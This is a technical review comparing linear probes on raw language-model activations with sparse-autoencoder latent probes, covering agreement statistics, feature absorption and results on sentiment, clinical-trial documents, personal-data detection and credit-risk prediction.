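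Published accuracies also put bounds on how often the two classifiers disagree. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, raw-activation probes averaged 95.62% and SAE probes 94.63%, so their labels differed on between about 1% and 10% of examples. On BIPIA, one of the datasets Fomin left out of training, the accuracies were 63.1% and 26.1%, so the two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 37% of the prompts.

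Equal AUCs are even weaker evidence that two classifiers make the same decisions, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Two classifiers that rank all the reviews in the same order have the same AUC, but if one labels 50% of them positive and the other 40%, they disagree on 10% of the reviews. To find out whether the rankings differ, a researcher should first set the thresholds so that both classifiers label the same share positive.

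### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one label is rare. Two classifiers that each flag a random 5% of messages agree on 90.5% of them, mostly by leaving the same messages unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the classifiers label shares a and b of the examples positive, then

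p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With 92% agreement and balanced predictions, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.84. If each classifier flags only 5% of messages, the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16. Out of 1,000 messages, each classifier would flag 50, but they would have only 10 of those in common.

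Researchers often describe kappa values using conventional bands. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) calls 0.06 "slight", 0.36 "fair" and 0.42 "moderate", and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls 0.83 "substantial-to-near-perfect".

These descriptions can make two accurate classifiers seem more alike than they are. With balanced classes and predictions, the 90% and 88% classifiers would have a kappa of about 0.61 even if their errors were independent, because both are usually right. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) argues that comparing how two systems decide requires analysing their errors on each example.

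### Comparing the errors

Such an analysis starts with a table of who is right and who is wrong. Here is an invented one for the same two classifiers on 1,000 reviews:

| | SAE probe right | SAE probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-activation probe right | 850 | 50 |
| Raw-activation probe wrong | 30 | 70 |

The classifiers agree on 92% of the reviews. They share 70 mistakes, and would be expected to share 12 if their errors were independent. Kappa can also be calculated from whether each classifier is right or wrong, instead of from the labels. The chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804, and kappa is 0.59, well below the 0.84 for the labels.

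McNemar's test uses the two cells where only one classifier is right, here 50 and 30, to test whether the accuracies differ:

χ² = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

This is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. With independent errors, the cells would be 108 and 88, and χ² would be 2.0. The same two-point gap in accuracy is therefore easier to detect when the classifiers share most of their mistakes. But the test can't show that two classifiers agree. If both cells were 100, χ² would be zero even though the classifiers disagreed on 200 reviews.

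McNemar's test can also compare two sets of labels when the correct labels are unknown. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* uses it to compare two classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed on 70.7% of 1,531 cases of one type, with a kappa of 0.36 and a χ² of 47.6. These figures imply roughly 300 disagreements in one direction and 150 in the other. If the classifiers had ranked the cases identically and differed only in their thresholds, all the disagreements would have been in the same direction.

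A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in a difference in AUC by resampling the test examples many times, keeping both classifiers' scores for each example together, and measuring how much the difference varies. Delisle and Tan resampled test examples this way to put 95% intervals on differences in accuracy between probes on two kinds of SAE.

Any measure of agreement also needs a baseline, such as the agreement between two raw-activation probes trained on different samples. If those two probes agree on only 93% of reviews, then 92% agreement between a raw-activation probe and an SAE probe is not low. The classifiers should also use the same tokens, as in a comparison of accuracy.

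### Disputed grammar labels

The clearest example of similar accuracy with different decisions comes from CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in their widest SAE that was active mainly on ungrammatical sentences and had an AUC of 0.76. It was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, many of which looked ungrammatical to the researchers. Logistic regression on raw activations also revealed wrong labels. When both classifiers marked a sentence as ungrammatical but the dataset labelled it grammatical, the classifiers were usually right.

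To check CoLA's labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. The researchers then trained three classifiers on the original labels: a raw-activation probe, an SAE probe with 128 latents and a classifier using only the grammar latent. On held-out sentences, all three matched the panel's majority vote about as often as CoLA's own labels did.

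On the disputed sentences alone, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, and the raw-activation probe was considerably worse. Since their overall accuracy was similar, the order must have been roughly reversed on the undisputed sentences. The first row below follows from the 25% figure, and the other two are invented to show the effect:

| | Disputed sentences (25%) | Undisputed sentences (75%) | All |
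|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA's labels | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Raw-activation probe | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Single latent | 60% | 80% | 75% |

In this example, the probe and the latent have the same accuracy, but they must give different labels to at least 30% of the disputed sentences and at least 10% of the undisputed ones, which together make up at least 15% of the dataset.

A likely explanation is that the raw-activation probe learned some of CoLA's labelling errors. It has thousands of weights to fit to the labels, so it can pick up patterns in the mistakes. SAE training had already fixed the latent's direction, so the labels could affect only which latent was chosen, its weight and the threshold. The 128-latent probe has more freedom to fit the labels than the single latent but less than the raw-activation probe, and its results on the disputed sentences were also between theirs.

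But the panel may sometimes be wrong. In the original validation of CoLA, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. Language models may tend to classify the same sentences as ungrammatical, which would bias the panel towards a latent from another language model over human labels.

### A punctuation shortcut

Another of the 113 tasks was to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. One latent had an AUC of 0.82, yet it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the last token was more often a full stop in the AI texts and more often a space in the human texts. Their classifiers used only the last token's activation, so they could easily use this accident of the dataset to separate the texts.

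They then applied the raw-activation probe to 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it too gave its highest scores to punctuation. Here the two methods do seem to make their decisions for the same bad reason. They could agree on nearly every text in this dataset and both fail on AI text that ends without a full stop.

The highest-scoring tokens don't show how much of each classifier's accuracy comes from punctuation. A direct test would remove the final punctuation and spaces from every text and count how many labels change. If both classifiers change their labels on the same texts, they probably share the punctuation shortcut.

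### Comparing directions

Another way to look for shared information is to compare the directions the probes use in activation space. For a raw-activation probe, this is the weight vector w. An SAE probe's weights apply to latents, so they need converting first. Its score is

score = Σ v_j f_j(x) + c

With ReLU or JumpReLU, an active latent has the value f_j(x) = e_j·x + b_j, where e_j is its row of the encoder matrix W_enc. A small change to the activation therefore affects the score through the direction

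u(x) = Σ v_j e_j, summed over the active latents only

The researcher can then compute the cosine similarity between u(x) and w. If either probe used standardised inputs, the researcher must first divide each of that probe's weights by the standard deviation of the corresponding input.

The comparison is only approximate because u(x) depends on which latents are active. Suppose two latents have encoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a weight of 1 in the SAE probe, and w is (1, 1). On a text that activates both latents, u(x) is (1, 1) and its cosine with w is 1. If only one is active, the cosine is 0.71. If neither is active, small changes to x don't affect the SAE probe. A researcher can average u(x) over many texts, but the average may not describe the probe's behaviour on any one of them.

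The forum post *making linear probes interpretable* combines the decoder directions instead, also weighted by the probe's weights, to make a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change a model's behaviour). This suits steering because each latent contributes its decoder direction to the reconstruction. The encoder directions are the right ones for finding which inputs change the probe's score.

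Cosines are also hard to interpret. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.017, so a value of 0.1 is low but probably not due to chance. Two probes can also have a low cosine and still give similar scores. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, an independent one has a standard deviation of 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, but the correlation between their scores is 0.83, because the first coordinate accounts for most of the variation in both. Activations often vary far more along some directions than others, so researchers should report the correlation between the scores as well as the cosine.

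Heindrich and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of answerable questions. They took the encoder direction of each of the best latents and compared it with the weights of ten raw-activation probes, each trained on a different random sample. They describe their findings in three parts:

- The ten probes were very similar to one another, although their accuracy on new datasets varied.
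- The latents were only slightly similar to the probes. The most accurate latent was the closest, though its cosine was still low.
- The latents were even less similar to one another.

Groups of up to five latents were more similar to the probes than single latents were. Heindrich and colleagues see this as weak evidence that a probe learns a specialised direction that combines more general latents. But combining almost any set of partly relevant directions should increase the similarity. For example, five latents at right angles to each other, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the probe, can be combined into a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.22.

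The low similarity fits the accuracies at layer 31. The best latents were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%, so the latents and the probe must have disagreed on at least 10% of questions, and possibly on as many as 30%.

An experiment that changes the activations would be more informative than a cosine. A researcher could remove the raw-activation probe's direction from every activation,

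x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

then run x′ through the SAE and score the unchanged SAE probe. If its AUC fell much further than after the removal of a random direction, it was relying on some of the same information. A small drop would suggest that it uses something else. One complication is that x′ may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data, which could disturb the latents for unrelated reasons.

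### Feature absorption

A latent can closely match a probe's direction and still miss examples that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic cause by studying a simple concept, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activations from Gemma 2 2B, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly the most similar, but none of the SAEs matched the probes' F1 scores.

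In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually did.

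Chanin and colleagues tested whether the language model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S-probe direction from the latent. They call this feature absorption, because a specific latent has absorbed part of a general latent's function.

SAE training encourages absorption because it keeps the number or total size of active latents low. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S" and another represents "short", and each has size 1 when present. Every activation for the word "short" contains both directions. The SAE can represent them with two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2. Or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and turn off the "starts with S" latent for this word, which reduces the penalty to 1 and still reconstructs the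 activation perfectly.

With δ as the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the expected cost for these two latents is

cost = p_both × (2 − δ) + p_S only

In a toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of examples and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the features occurred independently, it learned a separate latent for each.

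Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure probably understates absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

Absorption can make two classifiers label a word differently even when the probe and the SAE capture the same information. Both capture the "starts with S" direction in "short", but a classifier that uses only the main latent gets the word wrong. Adding the "short" latent would correct this case, but many other words could need their own latents, and an SAE probe limited to 16 latents would probably leave some out.

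Feature splitting causes fewer problems than absorption. One SAE split "starts with L" into one latent for capital letters and another for lower-case letters. A probe with both latents had a much higher F1 than a probe with either alone, and adding more latents helped little. Film sentiment is a much broader concept than a first letter, so the amount of absorption could be quite different for sentiment.

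### Do the selected latents explain a decision?

An SAE probe's score is a sum, so we can calculate exactly how much each latent contributed to a decision. For example, if a latent described as representing praise has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.4, it adds 2 to the score. But this explains the decision only if the latent's description is correct.

Some automatic descriptions of latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.782, but its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. Either that description was wrong, or the latent was detecting an accidental pattern in the headlines. A researcher would have to read the texts that activate the latent to find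 out.

The selected latents are also less stable than the labels. A lasso may keep either of two nearly identical latents, so two SAE probes can make almost the same decisions with different latents. Heindrich and colleagues found that training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD often gave considerably worse results. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so a latent selected on them might detect only that kind of mismatch.

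Raw-activation probes also allow some inspection, as the punctuation case showed. A researcher can run the probe over a large collection of text and read the highest-scoring passages. Kantamneni and colleagues note that this reveals only the probe's most relevant broad pattern, while latents can separate several patterns of different importance.

An SAE probe's latents explain that probe's decisions, but they don't necessarily explain those of a raw-activation probe with similar accuracy. To explain the raw-activation probe, the researcher could fit a sparse linear regression that predicts its scores from the latents, then check how much of the variance in its scores the regression explains on new texts. If the regression explains 60%, the latents partly explain the probe, and the texts with the largest prediction errors are the ones to read first.

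## What has been found for sentiment, documents and credit risk?

For sentiment, researchers have repeatedly tested raw-activation probes and SAE probes on the same texts, and the raw-activation probes have usually been at least as accurate. Fewer studies compare the two on documents, and their results differ. The two kinds of probe scored about the same on clinical-trial protocols, but a company that develops SAEs reports that SAE probes were clearly better at finding personal data in messages. For credit risk, there is little direct evidence. The experiments described below examine credit-related latents and predict loan defaults, but none tests both kinds of probe on the same loans.

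### Sentiment

All three experiments described here used both kinds of probe on the same texts.

One of the first tests was an informal one from 2023 on short IMDB film reviews. It used two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, and publicly available SAEs. One logistic regression used the last token's activation, and another used the SAE latents computed from that activation. The latents consistently gave lower test accuracy.

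Someone who reran the code found part of the reason. In early layers, the SAE probe's accuracy was low even on the training reviews, although a probe with thousands of inputs and about 1,000 examples should fit its training data easily. In layer 2, the same two latents were active on every review and all the others were always zero, so the probe had only two nonzero inputs per review. The SAE had learned those two directions to reconstruct general text, so they would have tracked sentiment only by luck.

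In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active across the dataset, and they probably preserved more of the information about sentiment. But they replaced roughly 1,000 coordinates, so the SAE still did not give the probe more usable inputs. A researcher can check for this problem before training a probe by counting the latents active on at least a few of the labelled texts.

Tillman and Mossing ran a much larger test at OpenAI. They used about 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, roughly half of them positive, and kept 1,706 for testing. The activations came from a layer about three quarters of the way through a version of GPT-4o. The SAE had about 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token, and the SAE probes used the 1,000 latents with the largest class differences. These were the main methods:

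| Method | Input to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Raw-activation probe | Last token's activation |
| Prompted probe | Last token's activation after a question about the text |
| Max-pooled SAE probe | Highest value of each latent over all tokens |
| Last-token SAE probe | Last token's latents |
| Direct question | None; the score is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" |

Prompted probing adds a question after the text, such as whether the text contains violence. The model computes its answer at the last token, so more of the relevant information should be available to the probe there.

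On sentiment, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token methods when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o holds most of the sentiment information at the last token, so that pooling over the other tokens mainly adds noise. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better than the max-pooled one, which supports this explanation.

A third SAE probe matched the raw-activation probe fairly closely. It used the last token's latents before the non-linear step σ, when they are still linear functions of the activation. A logistic regression on 1,000 of these values is therefore a linear probe on the raw activation, with its direction restricted to combinations of 1,000 encoder directions. Its good score is thus weak evidence that sparse latents help with sentiment.

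Max-pooled SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on three of the four tasks (harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions), but not on sentiment. For harassment, SAE probes with only 10 latents were competitive when labels were plentiful. Prompted probes needed the fewest labels overall, and with many labels they did about as well as SAE probes. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline that required no labels, but all three kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data.

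Prompted probes take more compute to run, because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. Putting the question after the text limits the extra compute when there are several questions. Suppose a text has 300 tokens and each of ten questions has 40. If the question comes first, the model must process the text again for each one, about 3,400 tokens in total, because its activations on the text depend on the question before it. If the question comes last, the model can process the text once and each question separately, for a total of 700 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last worked almost as well as putting it on both sides of the text.

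They also trained the harassment and violence probes on English and tested them on other languages, or trained them on one message format and tested them on another. In two of the four cases, max-pooled SAE probes did worse on the new language or format than raw-activation probes that had scored the same on the original kind of data. Prompted probes did at least as well as raw-activation probes in all four. The test did not include film reviews, so it doesn't show which sentiment probe would transfer best from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

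Tillman and Mossing used L1 with latents and L2 with raw activations, but the type of penalty made no observed difference, so it probably doesn't explain their results.

Delisle and Tan provide the most detailed numbers. Their main subject is massive activations, the few huge values that put most of an activation's variance along a single direction. These values make an SAE look better than it is. If w₁ is the share of the variance along that direction, then

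unexplained share = w₁ × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

If the main direction holds 99% of the variance (w₁ = 0.99), an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

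To see whether this matters for classification, they trained logistic regressions on SAE latents from eight models. Three of the four tasks concern sentiment or emotion: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Amazon product reviews, and Emotion, which sorts short messages into several emotions. The fourth, AG News, sorts news by topic. They chose latents by mutual information with the label inside each training fold and averaged each latent over the first 64 tokens. With 20 latents, the accuracies on the first three tasks were:

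| Model | SST-2 | Amazon | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.8% | 79.6% | 59.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.7% | 86.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.7% | 85.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.8% | 88.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.2% | 89.6% | 59.2% |

Twenty latents are enough to classify reviews as positive or negative fairly well. Emotion is harder to classify, partly because it has more than two classes. The newer, larger models beat Pythia 1.4B on it by at most 0.6 points.

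For probes on the full activation, Delisle and Tan give only the mean over all four tasks, including AG News:

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

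In all eight models, probes on the full activation scored 1.0 to 4.2 points higher than probes on 100 latents. Both kinds of probe averaged over the same tokens, so pooling doesn't explain the gap. The number of inputs might explain it, because the full-activation probes had between 768 and 4,096. A probe on several thousand latents would show how much of the gap comes from using only 100.

Delisle and Tan also trained their SAEs on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, compared with at least four billion for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so better SAEs might have narrowed the gap. But the result is consistent with the average over 113 tasks in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison and with the sentiment models in ProbeSAE, where ordinary latents also did worse than raw activations.

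Fixing the massive-activation problem barely changed the probes' accuracy. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training a second set of SAEs. In Qwen, this reduced the reconstruction error outside that direction by a third, but accuracy with 20 latents rose by only 0.4 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9). Removing the direction from the raw activations changed the full-activation probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model. The direction evidently carries little information that the probes use, and a better reconstruction score is a poor guide to how well latents will classify sentiment.

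Averaging over tokens gave much higher scores than using the last token in these experiments. With 20 latents, the score rose from 63.5% to 75.1% for GPT-2 and from 69.1% to 79.8% for Gemma 2 9B. This seems to contradict Tillman and Mossing, whose SAE probe did better on the last token.

Two differences could explain it. Only 64 latents are active on a single token, so most of the 20 selected latents will usually be zero there. This matters less when 1,000 latents are selected. Tillman and Mossing also placed each review in a message to a chat model, which computes the start of its reply at the last token and may already represent a judgement of the review there. Pooling is therefore worth testing again for each model and text format.

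### Documents

Document classification can mean labelling a whole document, such as whether a contract is a lease, or marking the relevant parts of it, such as every name and address. Whole-document classifiers need some form of pooling, which token-level classifiers don't because they give an answer at every token. For each task, one study tested both raw activations and SAE latents on the same data.

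#### Labelling whole documents

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) predicted the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols, the documents that set out a trial's design before it starts. The tasks include predicting whether a trial will stop early, whether it will last longer than the median, and whether it will have serious adverse events. Shen used a public SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

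The main classifier is a lasso on named latents:

1. One language model looks at passages that activate a latent and proposes a name, such as "specific tumor stage or grade criteria".
2. A second language model sees only the name and has to pick out other passages that activate the latent. Of 11,082 named latents, 1,772 passed this test.
3. Each protocol gets a 1 for a latent that is among the 24 most active on at least one of its first 512 tokens, and a 0 otherwise.
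4. An L1-penalised logistic regression on 1,600 of these latents predicts the outcome. The other 172 mostly reflect the registry's formatting.

Shen set C to 0.05. With 6,000 training trials, that makes λ about 0.0033 in the notation used here. The lasso kept 162 latents for trial completion, 186 for duration and 222 for adverse events. Shen had only 1,129 training trials for predicting whether a trial would be larger than the median, so he used the lasso to select 40 latents and then refitted the model on them with an L2 penalty.

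Because every input is 0 or 1, the prediction is a product of factors. A latent with weight w multiplies the odds by e^w when it is present. For one study of rectal cancer, the five largest factors were 1.25 and 1.25 towards stopping early, and 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78 towards completion. The remaining 30 latents together contributed a factor of 1.92:

1.25 × 1.25 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.78 × 1.92 ≈ 1.06

Odds of 1.06 correspond to a probability of 0.52 that the trial will stop early. Each factor comes with the passage that activated the latent most. Deleting these passages changed the predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones of similar length, so they affect the prediction. The passages don't show what causes trials to fail, because the weights reflect only associations in past trials.

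The direct comparison with raw activations uses a different SAE probe. This one keeps the latents' actual values instead of turning them into zeros and ones, and summarises each latent by its maximum, its mean and the share of tokens on which it is active. Shen fitted this probe and the raw-activation probe in the same way, both with an L2 penalty. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that guessing gives 50%:

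| Probe | Completion | Duration | Adverse events | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, actual values, L2 | 69.3 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 74.1 |
| Raw activations, L2 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| Difference | −1.1 | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| 95% interval | −3.7 to +1.5 | −0.4 to +4.1 | −2.6 to +1.3 | −0.5 to +4.4 |
| Named latents, 0 or 1 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 64.0 |

All four intervals include zero, so neither probe is clearly better. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both probes have the same type of penalty, but the intervals are wide enough to include a difference of two or three points.

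The readable classifier in the last row is 1.9 to 10.1 points less accurate. This gap is the combined effect of using zeros and ones instead of actual values, a shorter list of latents, half as many tokens and, on three of the tasks, an L1 penalty. The more accurate SAE probe is much harder to explain, because its five largest contributions make up only 2% to 3% of a prediction, compared with 38% for the readable classifier on trial completion.

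Shen also fitted the readable classifier to raw coordinates, and the SAE version was 7.9 points more accurate on trial completion. The comparison put the raw coordinates at a disadvantage, because Shen first set all negative values to zero and kept only the 2 largest of 4,096 coordinates on each token, which discards most of the activation. A probe on a random, untrained dictionary of the same size as the SAE came closer to the SAE probe's accuracy than the raw coordinates did. SAE training had a clearer effect on the names than on accuracy, as 46% of the selected SAE latents passed the naming test, compared with 20% of the random directions.

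Shen cut every protocol at 3,000 characters. For the duration and adverse-event tasks, this removed the section on treatments from nearly half the texts, so neither probe could use it. A researcher could instead split a long document into chunks, score each one and combine the scores, but would then also have to choose a pooling method for the chunks.

#### Marking tokens

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to AI agents run by the Japanese technology company Rakuten. This is not an independent test, because both companies took part in the work and Goodfire develops interpretability tools, including SAEs.

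The detector labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. It runs a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each message and uses an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12. To avoid using customers' personal data, the team trained the classifiers only on messages written by a language model. They tested them on similar synthetic messages, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to real ones, and on real messages from Rakuten's users.

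Goodfire reports that the SAE probe had higher recall than the raw-activation probe and the attention probes, especially on real messages. It also did better when some training labels were wrong. The main exception was English-only data, on which the raw-activation probe did better. Rakuten later deployed the SAE probe.

The team tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and picked the best for each type of input, a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations. Both use decision trees, so neither of the main classifiers was linear. Trees also suit latents better than raw coordinates, as explained earlier. The attention probes, which don't use trees, were closer to the SAE probe on real data. Goodfire's result is therefore good evidence for the SAE classifier as a whole, but it doesn't show that a linear SAE probe would beat a linear raw-activation probe.

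The result surprised the team, who suggest several possible reasons for it. The move from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than those in earlier studies. Their SAE had 8 latents per residual stream coordinate, while many earlier ones had 32, so it may have split concepts into fewer specialised latents. The task also concerned single tokens and included a lot of Japanese. The team did not isolate the effect of each cause, and their Japanese-only test used a different SAE and a different version of Llama.

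Scores for marking tokens depend on how the evaluation counts partly correct answers. Goodfire scored whole items, such as a full address, in two ways. An exact match requires the right start and end. A partial match requires the classifier to mark at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any type. If the classifier marks six of an address's eight tokens, it gets a partial match but not an exact match, and the two missing tokens might include the house number.

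Matching a whole address exactly is much harder than getting a single token right. If a detector gets each token right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight tokens in an address right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In practice, errors within an address tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher.

DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire argues for the probe on the grounds that a company already running Llama on each message can add more probes at almost no extra cost. Probing also worked far better than asking Llama to find the personal data, with Goodfire reporting F1 scores of 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for Llama's written answers.

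Invoices, forms and contracts differ from the texts in both studies because their meaning often depends on layout, which is partly lost when software turns a page into a sequence of tokens. For example, an amount can be a subtotal or a total depending on the box it is in. Invoices from one supplier also share a template, so a probe can learn the template instead of the field unless the researcher splits the data by supplier. For rare fields, such as a penalty clause in a contract, recall on that field matters more than accuracy over all tokens, because most tokens are not part of the field.

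### Credit risk

The studies here cover language models that predict whether borrowers will repay, and latents that respond to text about credit. None of them tests both a raw-activation probe and an SAE probe on the same credit data.

#### Latents that respond to credit risk

In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater of Barclays looked for financial concepts in an SAE with 16,384 latents on a small Gemma model. To find out what a latent represents, they set it to a high value at the token "X" and asked the model what the word "X" means. With latent 471, the model described the credit or financial risk associated with an organisation.

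They then tested whether this latent could improve the model's ratings of financial news. People had sorted sentences into five categories, from very positive to very negative, by what each sentence implied about a company's financial health or ability to repay its debts. The unmodified model rated 654 of the very positive sentences correctly and 769 as only somewhat positive. With latent 471 set high, it rated 953 correctly and 473 as somewhat positive. Its accuracy also improved in the other categories.

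This experiment changes the language model's answers instead of training a classifier on its latents. It suggests that latent 471 affects how the model judges financial news, but comparing answers with and without steering doesn't show that the effect comes from the latent's link to credit. A latent that only made the model's ratings more extreme would also turn many "somewhat positive" answers into "very positive" ones. Steering an unrelated latent by the same amount would help tell these explanations apart.

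Tatsat and Shater also built a simple SAE classifier for biased language in loan applications. They selected latents that were highly active on biased sentences they had made up, then scored each new text by the share of its active latents that belonged to this group. A sentence calling a loan high-risk because the applicant is "a single mother with irregular income" scored 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a neutral sentence about income and debt. All three biased examples scored above 0.36, and both neutral ones scored below 0.29.

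Five invented sentences can show how such a detector works, but not how accurate it is. The detector finds biased wording, which is different from a biased decision. A lender could treat two groups differently by using postcodes, even if its files contained no biased sentences.

In a third experiment, they trained a decision tree on latents from news headlines to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. Some of the most important latents respond to stock ticker symbols and place names. Such latents may not work on later data. For example, if one company's shares rose through most of the period studied, a latent for its ticker would predict rises in that period but might fail afterwards.

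#### Predicting defaults from loan records

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, predicted repayment on about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Each loan has 21 inputs, including the amount, the interest rate, the borrower's income and the loan's risk grade. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost, on 80% of the loans. They also wrote out each test loan as a list of named values and asked three language models for the probability of full repayment, with no training and no examples:

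| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 |
| LightGBM combined with Gemma | 0.70 |

With 79,200 test loans, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.002, so LightGBM's lead is not due to chance. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave worse results than LightGBM alone.

These scores measure the language models' written answers. A probe on their activations could score higher, as Goodfire's did for personal data. But the activations are computed from the same 21 values that LightGBM uses, so they can't contain more information about the borrower than the table. A language model's general knowledge of finance might still make that information easier to use when a lender has only a few hundred labelled loans. With more than 300,000, LightGBM can learn the patterns directly from the data.

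Probes on loan records need to be compared with a good tabular baseline. An AUC of 0.70 would look respectable next to the language models' own answers, but LightGBM already scores 0.73 with far less computation. The inputs also include some of LendingClub's own judgements, such as its risk grades. These summarise much of what it knew about a borrower, so a simple ranking by grade is also worth including as a baseline.

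Activations are more promising for text that doesn't fit easily in a table, such as a borrower's explanation of a missed payment or a loan officer's notes. AlMarri and colleagues removed the free-text fields from their data, including job titles, so their results don't cover this use. A direct way to measure the value of text is to add the probe's score to LightGBM's inputs and see how much its AUC rises.

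AlMarri and colleagues also used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM's result is not necessarily wrong, even though lenders charge risky borrowers more, because the model also uses the risk grade, which is closely related to the interest rate. Once the grade is accounted for, the rate's remaining effect could go either way. For the same reason, the weights of a probe with several correlated latents can be misleading as explanations.

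#### Calibration

Lenders need accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because they use them to set prices and reserves. The usual formula is

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

If a borrower owes $10,000 and the lender would lose 60% of it in a default, a default probability of 5% gives an expected loss of $300. At 10%, it is $600. Doubling every probability a probe gives doesn't change its AUC, since the ranking stays the same, but it would make the lender set aside twice as much money.

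Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. To check it, a researcher groups loans by predicted probability and compares each group with its actual default rate. If 1,000 loans have predictions near 5%, about 50 should default. Penalties and balanced training sets both distort a probe's probabilities, as described earlier. A common remedy is to fit two more numbers, a and c, on separate loans:

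p = sigmoid(a × z + c)

Here z is the probe's original score. A value of a above 1 counteracts the shrinkage caused by a penalty, and c moves all the probabilities up or down. For any positive a, the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

None of the comparisons above shows whether raw-activation probes or SAE probes are better calibrated, because AUC and accuracy at a fixed threshold don't measure calibration. L1 and L2 regularisation also shrink scores differently, so a fair comparison should recalibrate both probes on the same loans.

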